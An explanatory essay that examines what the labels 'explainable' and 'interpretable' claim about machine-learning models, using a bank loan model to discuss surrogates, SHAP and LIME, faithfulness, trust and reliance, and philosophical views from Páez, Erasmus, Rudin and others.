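# "Explainable" and "Interpretable" in Machine Learning: What the Words Claim and Whether They Affect Overconfidence

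## What the two words are applied to

People apply the words "explainable" and "interpretable" to machine-learning systems, programs that derive their rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Either word suggests that a person can find out how the system reaches its outputs. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for this, and companies also use the name to sell products.

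Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate a loan applicant's chance of default from her income, debts, payment history and a few dozen other facts, and refuses the loan if that chance is too high. The bank's website calls the model "explainable". A refused applicant could take this as a promise to show her the model's rules, a list of reasons, the real reasons, or reasons she can follow. Advice to banks tends not to specify which. MyJoyOnline's *Why 'Black Box' AI models fail governance standards in banking*, an opinion article from August 2026, recommends "Explainable AI (XAI) techniques" to banks that must justify their decisions to customers, regulators, auditors and boards, but an explanation that satisfies an auditor may be useless to a customer.

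### The loan model and the ways of explaining it

A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. If the bank's model is a neural network with millions of numerical weights, even the engineers who trained it cannot follow it. They could follow a ten-line table that adds and subtracts points, but the table would still be a black box to the applicant if the bank kept it secret. Rudin's real example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could follow it if the company published it.

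An inherently interpretable model is one that its makers built so that a person can follow how it reaches an output. A short decision tree would do for the bank: if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse; otherwise, if her debts exceed half her income, refuse; otherwise, lend. Rudin describes such models as "constrained in model form", and says that the right constraint depends on the field, so no single definition covers all cases. One common constraint is size. In a formulation that she gives, the training procedure looks for the model with the lowest value of

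$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of conditions}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of complexity. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the procedure adds another condition to the tree only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A bank may still have a reason to want the black box. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), a preprint, compared several models on 20,000 applications to a Southern European online lender, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. The interpretable benchmark was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the regression ranked the defaulter as riskier about 73% of the time, compared with about 79% for a neural network. The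 data come from one lender, but the gap is large enough to matter to a bank.

A bank could use an interpretable model and still treat one group of applicants unfairly. In the same comparison, Alcarva computed the disparate-impact ratio, which compares how often a disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision with how often everyone else does. It was 0.67 for the regression, which had no access to the sensitive attributes, and 0.58 for the neural network. Being able to follow a model might help someone notice such a disparity.

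If the bank keeps the neural network, it can add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), puts most XAI techniques in this group. Two forms of post hoc explanation are very common.

One is the surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the black box. To build it, the bank runs many applications through the neural network, records the decisions, and trains a small decision tree to predict them. The tree's training data doesn't include who repaid. The bank then shows people the tree as an explanation of the network.

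The other is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. The two best-known methods are SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) and LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). SHAP divides the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the black box only for cases resembling hers, then lists a few inputs with their weights in that simple model.

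Some made-up numbers show what a SHAP output looks like. Say the average predicted risk of default is 15% and the network gives this applicant 32%. SHAP might assign +10 points to her debts, +6 to a missed payment, +3 to a short time in her current job and −2 to her income. These add up to the 17 points that separate her from the average, and the method guarantees that they will:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

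Here $f(x)$ is the prediction for applicant $x$, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction, and $\phi_i$ is the score of input $i$ out of $M$ inputs. To get each score, SHAP averages the change in the expected prediction when one learns the value of that input, over every order in which one could learn the inputs. LIME makes altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. LIME is therefore both a surrogate and a feature attribution. Lundberg and Lee treat every explanation of a prediction as a model that approximates the original model.

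### Access, account, truth and understanding

People who call the loan model explainable or interpretable may mean that someone has access to its workings, that someone has given an account of those workings, that the account is true, or that the person who receives the account understands it. Each of these can be true without the next, though it is easy to assume that the next follows.

Access to a model's internals does not by itself explain its decisions. The bank could give the refused applicant, or an auditor, all the neural network's weights without describing how it reached the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to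 a description of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the decision, in a form that let the customer see which personal data were used and how. Merely communicating the algorithm would not be enough. Even a model with a very simple form can be too large to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to comprehend it, even if they can inspect every weight.

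An account can also be false. Rudin's simplest case is a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. For one applicant in ten, it gives the wrong decision, and so presumably the wrong reasons. A surrogate that agrees more often can still give false reasons. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a defendant would be told that the model predicted his arrest because he is black. In the bank's case, the network might use income and debt while the surrogate uses postcode, since poorer applicants live in particular places. The surrogate would get most decisions right but give the applicant a false reason for her rejection.

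The surrogate here lacks faithfulness, the usual term for how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. An unfaithful explanation can still sound very convincing, as the postcode rule may. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model is right about the world, so a faithful explanation of a bad loan model would accurately describe its bad reasoning.

Feature attributions raise the same question less obviously. LIME fits its explanation to a random sample of altered files, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this kind of fitting as a source of uncertainty in the explanation, on top of any uncertainty in the prediction. SHAP scores are usually approximations, because exact scores are hard to compute, and some of the shortcuts that Lundberg and Lee describe assume that the inputs are independent. In a loan file they aren't, because income, debt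 and length of employment are correlated. The scores still add up to the prediction, so a loan officer can't easily see that they are approximate.

In US lending, whether an explanation of a model is true can matter legally. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), told lenders that they must give a refused applicant specific and accurate reasons, however complex their model is. It added in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the circular still describes the problem clearly.

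The same circular contains a good example of a true account that the recipient does not understand. It quotes the official interpretations of the lending regulation, under which a lender must disclose the actual reason for a refusal, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not describe how or why the factor counted against her. She might reasonably guess that old cars break down and cost money, or that the bank wanted the car as security, but she could not tell from the lender's letter which guess was right, if either.

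Whether an account is understandable depends on who reads it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) includes the audience in its definition of explainability for this reason. A table of SHAP scores may be clear to a bank's data scientists and mean little to its customers. Professionals can also misread an account that looks simple, such as the weights of a linear model. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when inputs are correlated, a weight doesn't adequately show what its input contributes. A loan officer who sees a small weight on income could conclude that income hardly matters, even though the model is picking up much of its effect through length of employment.

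A person can also have a later one of the four things without the earlier ones. The bank could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, after confirming this by running the model again with the lower figure. The statement is true and she understands it, though she has had no access to the model and has learned very little about how it works. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Rudin considers it insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. The applicant could also understand the false story about her postcode perfectly and come away with a clear but mistaken idea of the model.

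### Trust, reliance and overconfidence

Trust and reliance, two terms for how people respond to a label or an explanation, are also easy to mix up. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows the engineering psychologists Lee and See in defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, so a loan officer relies on the model when she follows its output in a decision, whatever she thinks of it.

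Researchers normally measure trust with a questionnaire, such as a twelve-item scale on which people rate their trust in an automated system. They can measure reliance by recording how far people move towards the model's advice. If the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 30%, and settles on 20%, she has moved halfway.

A questionnaire about trust can't replace this second measurement, because trust is only one influence on what people do. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the others. An officer with eighty files to clear by noon may follow a model she distrusts, and an officer who trusts the model may overrule it because she trusts her own judgment more. Their paper is a position paper and its argument is mostly conceptual, but they cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which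 people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the experimental work, also notes several studies in which self-reports did not match behaviour.

This has made the experiments hard to compare. Scharowski and colleagues discuss two examples. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and measured trust by how often they went along with the machine's prediction. They found that explanations increased trust. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided on university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations made no difference. These findings may well not contradict each other, since the researchers measured different things.

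Over-trust is trusting a model or tool more than its performance or the evidence warrants. High trust doesn't establish over-trust unless we also know how good the model is, because an officer who trusts an accurate model a great deal may trust it about the right amount. Reliance also has to be judged against the model's accuracy, since it is useful when people follow correct outputs and harmful when they follow wrong ones.

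Overconfidence means being surer of one's own understanding or judgement than its accuracy warrants. If the officer says she is 90% certain each time she predicts how the model will treat an applicant, but is right only 60% of the time over many applicants, she is overconfident about her understanding of the model. She can be overconfident in this way without trusting the model. After reading the surrogate's rule about postcodes, she might be convinced that the network is crude and unfair, override it whenever she can, and be quite wrong about how it works.

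### Three views of what the words promise

There are roughly three views on what a bank claims when it calls a model "explainable" or "interpretable". Some people hold that "explainable" is the stronger claim because explanation is factive, meaning that a false account explains nothing, whereas an interpretation can be partial or mistaken and still be an interpretation. Others hold that "interpretable" is the stronger claim because it means a person can follow the model's own workings, whereas a bank can call any black box "explainable" once it has attached a post hoc explanation. Still others hold that neither word has a fixed meaning, so the applicant learns nothing definite from the label until the bank specifies the model, method and audience.

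## The view that "explainable" claims more

The argument that "explainable" claims more than "interpretable" starts from the premise that an explanation must be true. If a loan officer gives an applicant a false account of why a network refused the loan, she hasn't explained the refusal, even if she believes the account and the applicant is satisfied. So a bank that calls its network explainable implies that someone can give a true account of why the network decides as it does.

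Interpreting seems to demand less than explaining. To interpret something is to assign it a meaning, which can be partial or wrong. Two critics who read the same poem in incompatible ways have both interpreted it. On this reasoning, a bank that calls its network interpretable claims only that people can make some sense of it.

Different writers defend different steps of this argument. The philosopher Andrés Páez comes closest to holding all of them in *Axe the X in XAI*. He argues that neural networks cannot meet the scientific standard for "explanation", and he would rather call the field "interpretable machine learning" or "understandable AI". His stated reason is that "explainable AI" names a goal nobody can reach, which isn't quite the same as saying that interpretations may be mistaken. Rudin ranks the two words in the opposite order.

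### Why an explanation would have to be true

The truth requirement, or factivity, comes from the philosophy of science. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, traces it to Carl Hempel, who held that the statement of what happened and the statements that explain it must all be true. The usual argument for the requirement is that false theories would otherwise count as explanations. Ptolemy's astronomy, which had the sun circling the earth, would explain the motions of the planets, and phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would explain fire. People took both theories for explanations because they made sense of what people saw, but both are false.

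Páez also discusses an example from the philosopher Pritchard. A man believes that vandals burned down his house, when in fact faulty wiring did. His explanation is clear to him, but he doesn't understand why his house burned down. The applicant who was given the surrogate's explanation about her postcode is in the same position if the network refused her because of her debts.

In early AI the requirement was easy to meet. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes MYCIN, a program that applied rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. Doctors could question it about its advice and follow the reasoning. When a program of this kind lists the rules it has just used, the list is almost automatically accurate. A neural network has no such list, and a surrogate's rules may not reflect how the network reached its output. Mattioli and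 colleagues report that another philosopher, Durán, denies that current XAI methods give genuine explanations.

Páez thinks the obstacle is lack of access. To state the true cause of a refusal, someone would have to trace it through the network, and he argues that no one can do this for a particular decision, even with the training data, the weights and the structure. People can still accurately describe what the network is for and how it works in general, but the applicant wants to know why she was refused. He concludes that the field should aim for understanding instead, which he thinks can rest partly on falsehoods. If he is right, a bank that uses a neural network can't honestly call its decisions explainable in the scientific sense.

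### What "interpretable" promises

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) write that "interpretability alone is insufficient", and that explainable models are interpretable by default while interpretable models are not always explainable. In their account, explainability requires an explanation to be both interpretable and complete. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system's internals simply enough for a particular person to understand, in a vocabulary meaningful to that person. It is complete to the extent that it describes the system's operation accurately and lets people anticipate its behaviour in more situations.

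This looks like the factive argument in other terms, since a description can be easy to follow but inaccurate. Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's warning that people prefer simple descriptions, so researchers who test explanations only on people may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They add that it is unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limitations those people can't understand.

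But their definition of explainability is looser than these worries suggest. It covers models that can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust, *or* produce insights into the causes of its decisions. Read literally, the "or" would make a model explainable just because people trust it. The paper is good evidence that some researchers rank the words this way, but weaker evidence that they do so because they think explanations must be true.

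A report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ties truth to explanation more directly. Broniatowski (2021) says in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. In his example, a car's "check engine" light comes on. The explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

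He takes the distinction from experimental psychology, where one idea is that people form two mental pictures of a number at the same time, one with the exact detail and a simpler "gist" that keeps only the differences that matter for a decision. Suppose a weather model gives a low probability of rain. A beachgoer may take away "essentially no chance of rain" and go to the beach, while a meteorologist who looks at the model's coefficients may recognise an approaching cold front and make other plans. They have interpreted the same model differently, and one of them may be wrong. This fits the idea that an interpretation can be simplified or mistaken, and that a model can have more than one.

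It doesn't follow that interpretation is the smaller task. An engineer at the bank could explain how the network arrived at a 32% risk of default without knowing whether 32% is too high for this kind of loan. To interpret the number, she would need to know how much risk the bank is willing to take and what the loan is for. Broniatowski says that an explanation describes how an output came about, regardless of what the output means to the person making the decision, so a bank could make its system explainable without making it interpretable. His report supports the view that explanations must be accurate, but it doesn't treat explainability and interpretability as different degrees of the same thing.

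Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, come closer to the premise about interpretation by defining interpretability in terms of someone "assigning a subjective meaning" to an object. For them, explainability means producing details or reasons about how the object works, which give the person something easier to interpret. They call explainability the more general concept, which agrees with the ranking, but their definition doesn't require the details to be true. They also quote Hansen and Rieger, who say explainability covers interpretability plus an approximation close enough for people to audit, and "close enough" is a lower standard than Hempel's.

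Some people who prefer "interpretable" don't think it claims less than "explainable". Stephen Downes, who runs a Canadian website about learning, writes that "explainable" is the wrong word for discussions of responsible AI. He argues that explaining means answering a "why" question, while interpreting includes this and also finding the meaning of various aspects of the system. By that definition, an interpretable system has to offer everything an explainable one does, and more. Downes also quotes, with apparent approval, Andrew Hoblitzell's strong claim that interpretability increases confidence in a model, reduces bias, and ensures that the model is compliant and ethical.

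The step about interpretation has a further problem. The argument depends on reading "explain" as explaining successfully and "interpret" as only trying to interpret, but each word can be used either way. People say that a suspect's explanation was a lie, so an explanation can be merely an account that someone offers. A court interpreter who gets the testimony wrong has failed at her job, so someone who asks for an interpretable contract presumably wants to be able to read it correctly. Explaining and interpreting both seem to require some truth when they succeed, but not when they are only attempted.

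"Explain" probably still implies correctness more strongly than "interpret" does. "Phlogiston explains fire" sounds false once we learn that phlogiston doesn't exist, while "Freud interpreted the dream" can be true even if Freud was wrong about the dream. But this difference is a weak reason to rank "explainable" above "interpretable", and a refused applicant couldn't rely on it when reading the bank's website.

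### Whether every network is already explainable

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accept that an explanation must accurately fit the world but reach the opposite conclusion from Páez. They think that neural networks are already explainable but that people lack understanding.

A tiny made-up network shows what they mean. It takes two facts about an applicant: $d$, her debts as a share of her income, and $m$, which is 1 if she missed a payment in the past year and 0 if she didn't. It computes

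$$z = \max(0,\; 2d + m - 1), \qquad \text{risk} = 0.1 + 0.2z$$

and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.25. If the applicant's debts are 60% of her income and she has missed a payment, $z$ is 1.2 and her risk is 0.34, so the bank refuses her. The refusal follows deductively from the formulas, the bank's limit and the two facts about her. On Hempel's best-known account, an explanation has this shape: true general rules and true particular facts, from which the outcome follows.

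A real network has the same shape but is much bigger. Gilpin and colleagues cite ResNet, a popular design for classifying images, which has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one image. Erasmus and colleagues argue that size doesn't affect whether something is an explanation, because a deduction too long for anyone to read is still a deduction.

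Their example is a version of ResNet that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms and matched expert assessments 77% of the time in testing. They would explain one of its classifications by listing every weight and connection, along with the numbers that encode the image, and deriving the output from them. They also sketch three other philosophical accounts of explanation, one that uses statistical laws and two that cite causes or mechanisms, and argue that neural networks satisfy all of them.

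A radiologist could do nothing with such a list, and Erasmus and colleagues don't pretend otherwise. In their view people can explain things that they don't understand, because understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation. Interpretation is what one does to an explanation to get another explanation that is easier to understand. In the tiny network, for instance, the "max" has no effect on anyone whose $2d + m$ is above 1, and for those applicants the calculation simplifies to

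$$\text{risk} = 0.4d + 0.2m - 0.1$$

This gives the same 0.34 and is easier to read. Erasmus and colleagues would call it a local interpretation, because it covers only some of the original's cases. They also class LIME and SHAP as local methods, and note that in practice such methods are often approximate too.

If they are right, the applicant learns almost nothing from being told that a model is "explainable", because the word would apply to any neural network, even one that its owner couldn't explain to anybody. "Interpretable" would be the harder standard to meet, since the bank would have to turn ten billion operations into something she can follow. One can therefore agree that explanations must be true and still reject the view that "explainable" claims more than "interpretable".

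Páez replies that this thesis is trivial if an explanation is just whatever caused the output, known or unknown, because every output has causes. He considers it false if it means that people can always write down a true description of those causes. One of his reasons is that Hempel required general laws, whereas the weights of a trained network are particular facts about that network. This is a fair objection to calling the list of weights a Hempelian explanation, but it has less force against the accounts that cite causes or mechanisms.

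He also argues that nobody can verify which weights a network uses, since many different sets of weights would predict equally well. This seems wrong for a bank that owns its network. Someone with only the training data couldn't work out the weights, but the bank has them in a file. Unless the system adds randomness when it runs, an engineer could repeat the calculation for the applicant and get the same number.

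His better point is that even when every weight is visible, nobody can easily say what the weights mean in terms of income and debts, because each input's effect depends on the others. Erasmus and colleagues could agree and call this a lack of understanding. So the dispute is partly about whether an explanation has to use terms that somebody cares about. A refused applicant would want it to, since a list of 50 million numbers wouldn't explain much to her.

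Páez also sees a problem with how they treat surrogates. The simplified formula above is exact within its range, but surrogates usually only approximate the black box. If explanations have to be accurate, an approximate surrogate isn't an explanation of the network's output, even though Erasmus and colleagues define an interpretation as something that yields an explanation.

### How much falsehood an explanation can contain

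The same difficulty affects most post hoc explanations, because most are approximations. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue that approximations are useful but work more like scientific models than everyday explanations. They compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for much engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know where it fails.

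The simplified formula for the tiny network has the same weakness outside its range. For an applicant with no missed payments and debts at 20% of income, it gives a risk of −0.02, which is obviously wrong because a risk can't be negative. For an applicant with debts at 30%, it gives 0.02, which looks plausible but is also wrong, because the network gives 0.1. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that people who don't know the limits of a local approximation will find it incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst. They also say that researchers at the time generally avoided testing where their approximations held.

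In their account, everyday explanations give the reason one thing happened instead of another, select a few causes, and take place in a conversation. A simplified model is more like a "do it yourself kit" that a trained person can use to answer her own what-if questions. A bank that has given its customers only a simplified model hasn't yet explained anything to them in the everyday sense, which also gives some support to the view that calling a model "explainable" is a strong claim.

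Páez accepts the comparison with scientific models but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if we can't get true explanations of black boxes, approximate models are the best available way to understand them. A subway map, he points out, helps passengers find their way because it distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, though it must get the lines, stations and intersections right. In another of his examples, an engineer uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer therefore can't understand the collapse.

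Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for models like these. He still doesn't want to call them explanations, because he thinks the word would lose any definite meaning if it covered everything that helps people understand. Other philosophers would apply the word more broadly and try to specify which falsehoods are harmless.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, approaches this through idealisation, the deliberate distortion of reality in a scientific theory or model. For example, the ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists can check this by adding terms that correct for the interactions, and the corrections are tiny in these conditions.

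She contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To keep the computation manageable, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but that nitrogen from farms spread much further. As a result, the model overestimated the farms' share of the pollution and underestimated the highways' share. The modellers later dropped the assumption.

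Both models contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be the problem. Sullivan applies a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealisation distorts only things that make no difference to the outcome. The bank could reasonably leave out a dozen inputs that together changed the applicant's risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but it couldn't reasonably tell her the story about her postcode, because that story replaces the factor that affected the outcome with one that didn't.

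Researchers disagree about whether LIME and SHAP pass this test. According to Sullivan, Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, thinks feature-attribution methods are successful idealisations of this kind because they simplify, flag what made the difference, and concentrate on a specific causal pattern in the model. Sullivan disagrees and finds that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail, though she suggests remedies.

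She cites a comparison in which the best attribution method agreed with the black box at most about 85% of the time. Her test doesn't measure agreement on outputs, so that figure doesn't settle much by itself. A result by Slack and colleagues is more damaging. They made SHAP and LIME produce explanations that hid the feature that mattered most. Because this manipulation was deliberate, it doesn't show how often the methods go wrong when used honestly, but applicants and regulators have reason to worry about a bank that wants to conceal what its network relies on.

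If Sullivan is right, the premise about truth holds only in a weaker form. An explanation can contain falsehoods, as long as it is right about what made the difference. Páez describes a similar view, on which understanding requires only that the central claims be true. "Explainable" would still mean more than that people can make some sense of the model, although the bank and its customers may disagree about which factors are central.

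*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different standard. It follows the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a scientific theory needs to agree with everything people observe but needn't be true about what they can't observe. The model's owner would keep a surrogate that reproduces every recorded decision of the black box, and revise it whenever a new decision contradicts it. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time would not meet this standard.

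In another way, the standard is undemanding, because Müller and colleagues do not claim that the surrogate reproduces how the black box actually reaches its decisions. A rule about postcodes could pass as long as it matched every recorded decision, even if the network had never used postcodes. A bank with such a surrogate could truthfully say that its account fits all of the network's recorded decisions. This is less than a true explanation, but customers and auditors would at least know what the bank was claiming.

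Others question whether faithfulness to the model should be the main test of an explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, contrasts faithfulness with a social-constructivist standard, which considers what a person takes an explanation to mean and how it helps her make sense of her situation. The study warns that users may find faithful explanations opaque or arbitrary. Explanations that imitate how people explain things to each other can be useful and persuasive, but may have little to do with what the model did.

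*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* treats a weak connection to the model as a fault and predicts that explanations which serve only one of the two aims will do badly at the other. It therefore does not claim that the meaning people take away is all that matters. If that were all that mattered, explanation would be no more factive than interpretation, and "explainable" would not claim more than "interpretable".

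### True explanations that leave things out

An explanation can also be true but leave out most of what there is to know. Suppose the bank with the tiny network tells the applicant that it refused her because she missed a payment. This is true, at least in the sense that without the missed payment her risk would have been 0.14 and she would have got the loan. But halving her debts to 30% of her income would have brought her risk to 0.22, which would also have got her the loan. The bank has left out this more useful fact, since she can pay off debts but can't undo a missed payment.

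Gilpin and colleagues' notion of completeness combines accuracy with how many situations an explanation lets people anticipate, and an explanation can have one without the other. The statement about the missed payment is accurate but helps people anticipate the effect of only one kind of change. A surrogate's rule about postcodes might predict most of a network's decisions and be entirely wrong about how the network makes them. Gilpin and colleagues note that revealing all of a neural network's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation, which is the same unreadable list that Erasmus and colleagues have in mind.

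Ordinary explanations are partial. Someone who asks why a bridge fell wants to hear about the cracked girder, not the history of every bolt. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on an established distinction between full causal explanations and ordinary, partial ones, and say that people who ask for explanations of AI systems are in effect asking for the ordinary kind. So even if "explainable" implies that the explanation is true, it needn't imply that anyone fully understands the model.

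Explanations from early expert systems had this limitation. According to Čyras and colleagues, the first generation of these systems could show users the rules that had led to a decision. The list of rules was accurate, but critics complained that users learned too little about the system's general goals and strategy.

Even a complete and accurate explanation of a model may not explain the outcome it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this point about scientific research, but it applies to lending too. Suppose the bank's network predicts defaults very well, and SHAP faithfully shows that it relies heavily on how long applicants have been in their jobs. An economist who concluded that short employment causes default could be wrong, because both could be effects of something else, such as factories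 closing in the region.

The bank checks the network's reliability by comparing its predictions with who defaulted, and checks the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither check compares how the network reaches its predictions with how people come to default, so Oh and Jin argue that perfecting both would not close the gap. A bank could have an explainable model of default and still be unable to explain why people default. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of a model can suggest a hypothesis about how the world might work, but only when researchers bring in independent theory or evidence.

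US lending law already treats truth and completeness separately. A lender's reasons for refusing credit have to be the real ones, but Regulation B, which Broniatowski quotes, requires only the "principal reasons", so the lender doesn't have to list them all.

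## The view that "interpretable" claims more

Rudin treats "interpretable" as the stronger claim because it describes the model that makes the decisions. In her usage, a bank that calls its loan model interpretable claims to have restricted the model's form so that people can follow it. A bank that calls its model explainable has kept the black box and claims only to have a second model that describes the first, perhaps poorly.

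Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with a model of three rules to show how much a restricted model can do. CORELS, a method that searches for short lists of rules, produced the smaller model from Florida records. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, the two models had similar rates of each kind of error.

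A defendant could apply the three rules to himself in a few seconds, and he would notice if a clerk had mistyped his age. With COMPAS he probably wouldn't. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

compared with about 3% for a form with three entries. Adding an explanation to COMPAS would not remove any of these mistakes.

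### Why a separate explanation falls short

Rudin writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation that matched the black box completely would equal it. The bank could then use the explanation instead of its network to make lending decisions, which would mean that the original model had been interpretable. If the bank still needs the network, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

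This works for surrogates, which are supposed to stand in for the whole model, but less well for explanations that describe only part of a model. A counterfactual explanation can be entirely true even though a lender couldn't use it in place of the model to decide on loans. Rudin's separate complaint about such incomplete explanations is that they can leave out too much to be useful. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network used, to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on its roof and backyard but doesn't say how. An interpretable agent would show how the roof and backyard compare with those of similar houses, and what those houses sold for.

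Suppose the bank's network refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants. The bank fits a small decision tree as a surrogate, and the tree matches the network's decision for 900 of them. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 mismatches are people whom the network refused and the tree would have accepted. The tree can't explain those refusals, because it predicts that these people got the loan. A surrogate with 90% agreement therefore can't explain the decision to 30% of the refused applicants, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. A rule of lending to everyone would have reached 80% agreement without describing the network at all.

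Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either. The conclusion about the black box doesn't seem to follow, since the bank might trust its network because of its record of predicting defaults. The bank can also compare the network's answers with the tree's and withhold the tree's explanation from the 100 people for whom they differ, but it can't as easily tell which of the other 900 explanations give the wrong reasons.

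Even agreement on all 1,000 wouldn't settle this. Suppose the network refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000, and that the people in the sample who earn less than this all live in two postcodes where none of the better-paid applicants live. A tree that refuses people from those two postcodes will agree with the network on the whole sample. But if someone who earns $50,000 then applies from one of those postcodes, the network will lend to her, while the tree will predict a refusal. A poorer applicant who relied on the tree and moved house would be refused again, because her income would still be below $30,000.

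The bank could catch this error by changing the postcode in a refused applicant's file, leaving her income alone, and running the network again. The answer would stay the same, so the postcode can't have been the reason. A post hoc method can therefore do more than match the network's outputs. But real files have dozens of correlated inputs, and changing one at a time can produce applicants unlike any in the data. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, warns that many explanation methods depend on how a model behaves between its training examples, where the results can be unreliable.

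Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made the postcode mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a variable that matters in the linear approximation need not matter in COMPAS itself. But she and her co-authors later wrote that it is still unclear whether COMPAS depends on race, and outsiders can't check while the formula is secret.

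Some recent statements of the case go further than this evidence allows. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes post hoc explanations as approximations of a system's outputs, made by a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". This fits the postcode tree, but SHAP scores have at least one formal connection, since they must add up to the model's prediction. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which opposes the critics, attributes to them the claim that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is due to chance. This also seems too strong, because post hoc methods produce explanations by querying the model or examining its workings.

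Still, people can't tell a good match from a bad one by looking. Leblanc reproduces an example in which researchers trained two networks on pictures of handwritten digits, one with the correct labels and the other with random ones. The second network had learned nothing about digits, but its saliency maps looked similar to the first network's. Someone who saw only the maps could easily have concluded that both networks recognised the shape of a zero.

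### The word "explanation" and the two fields

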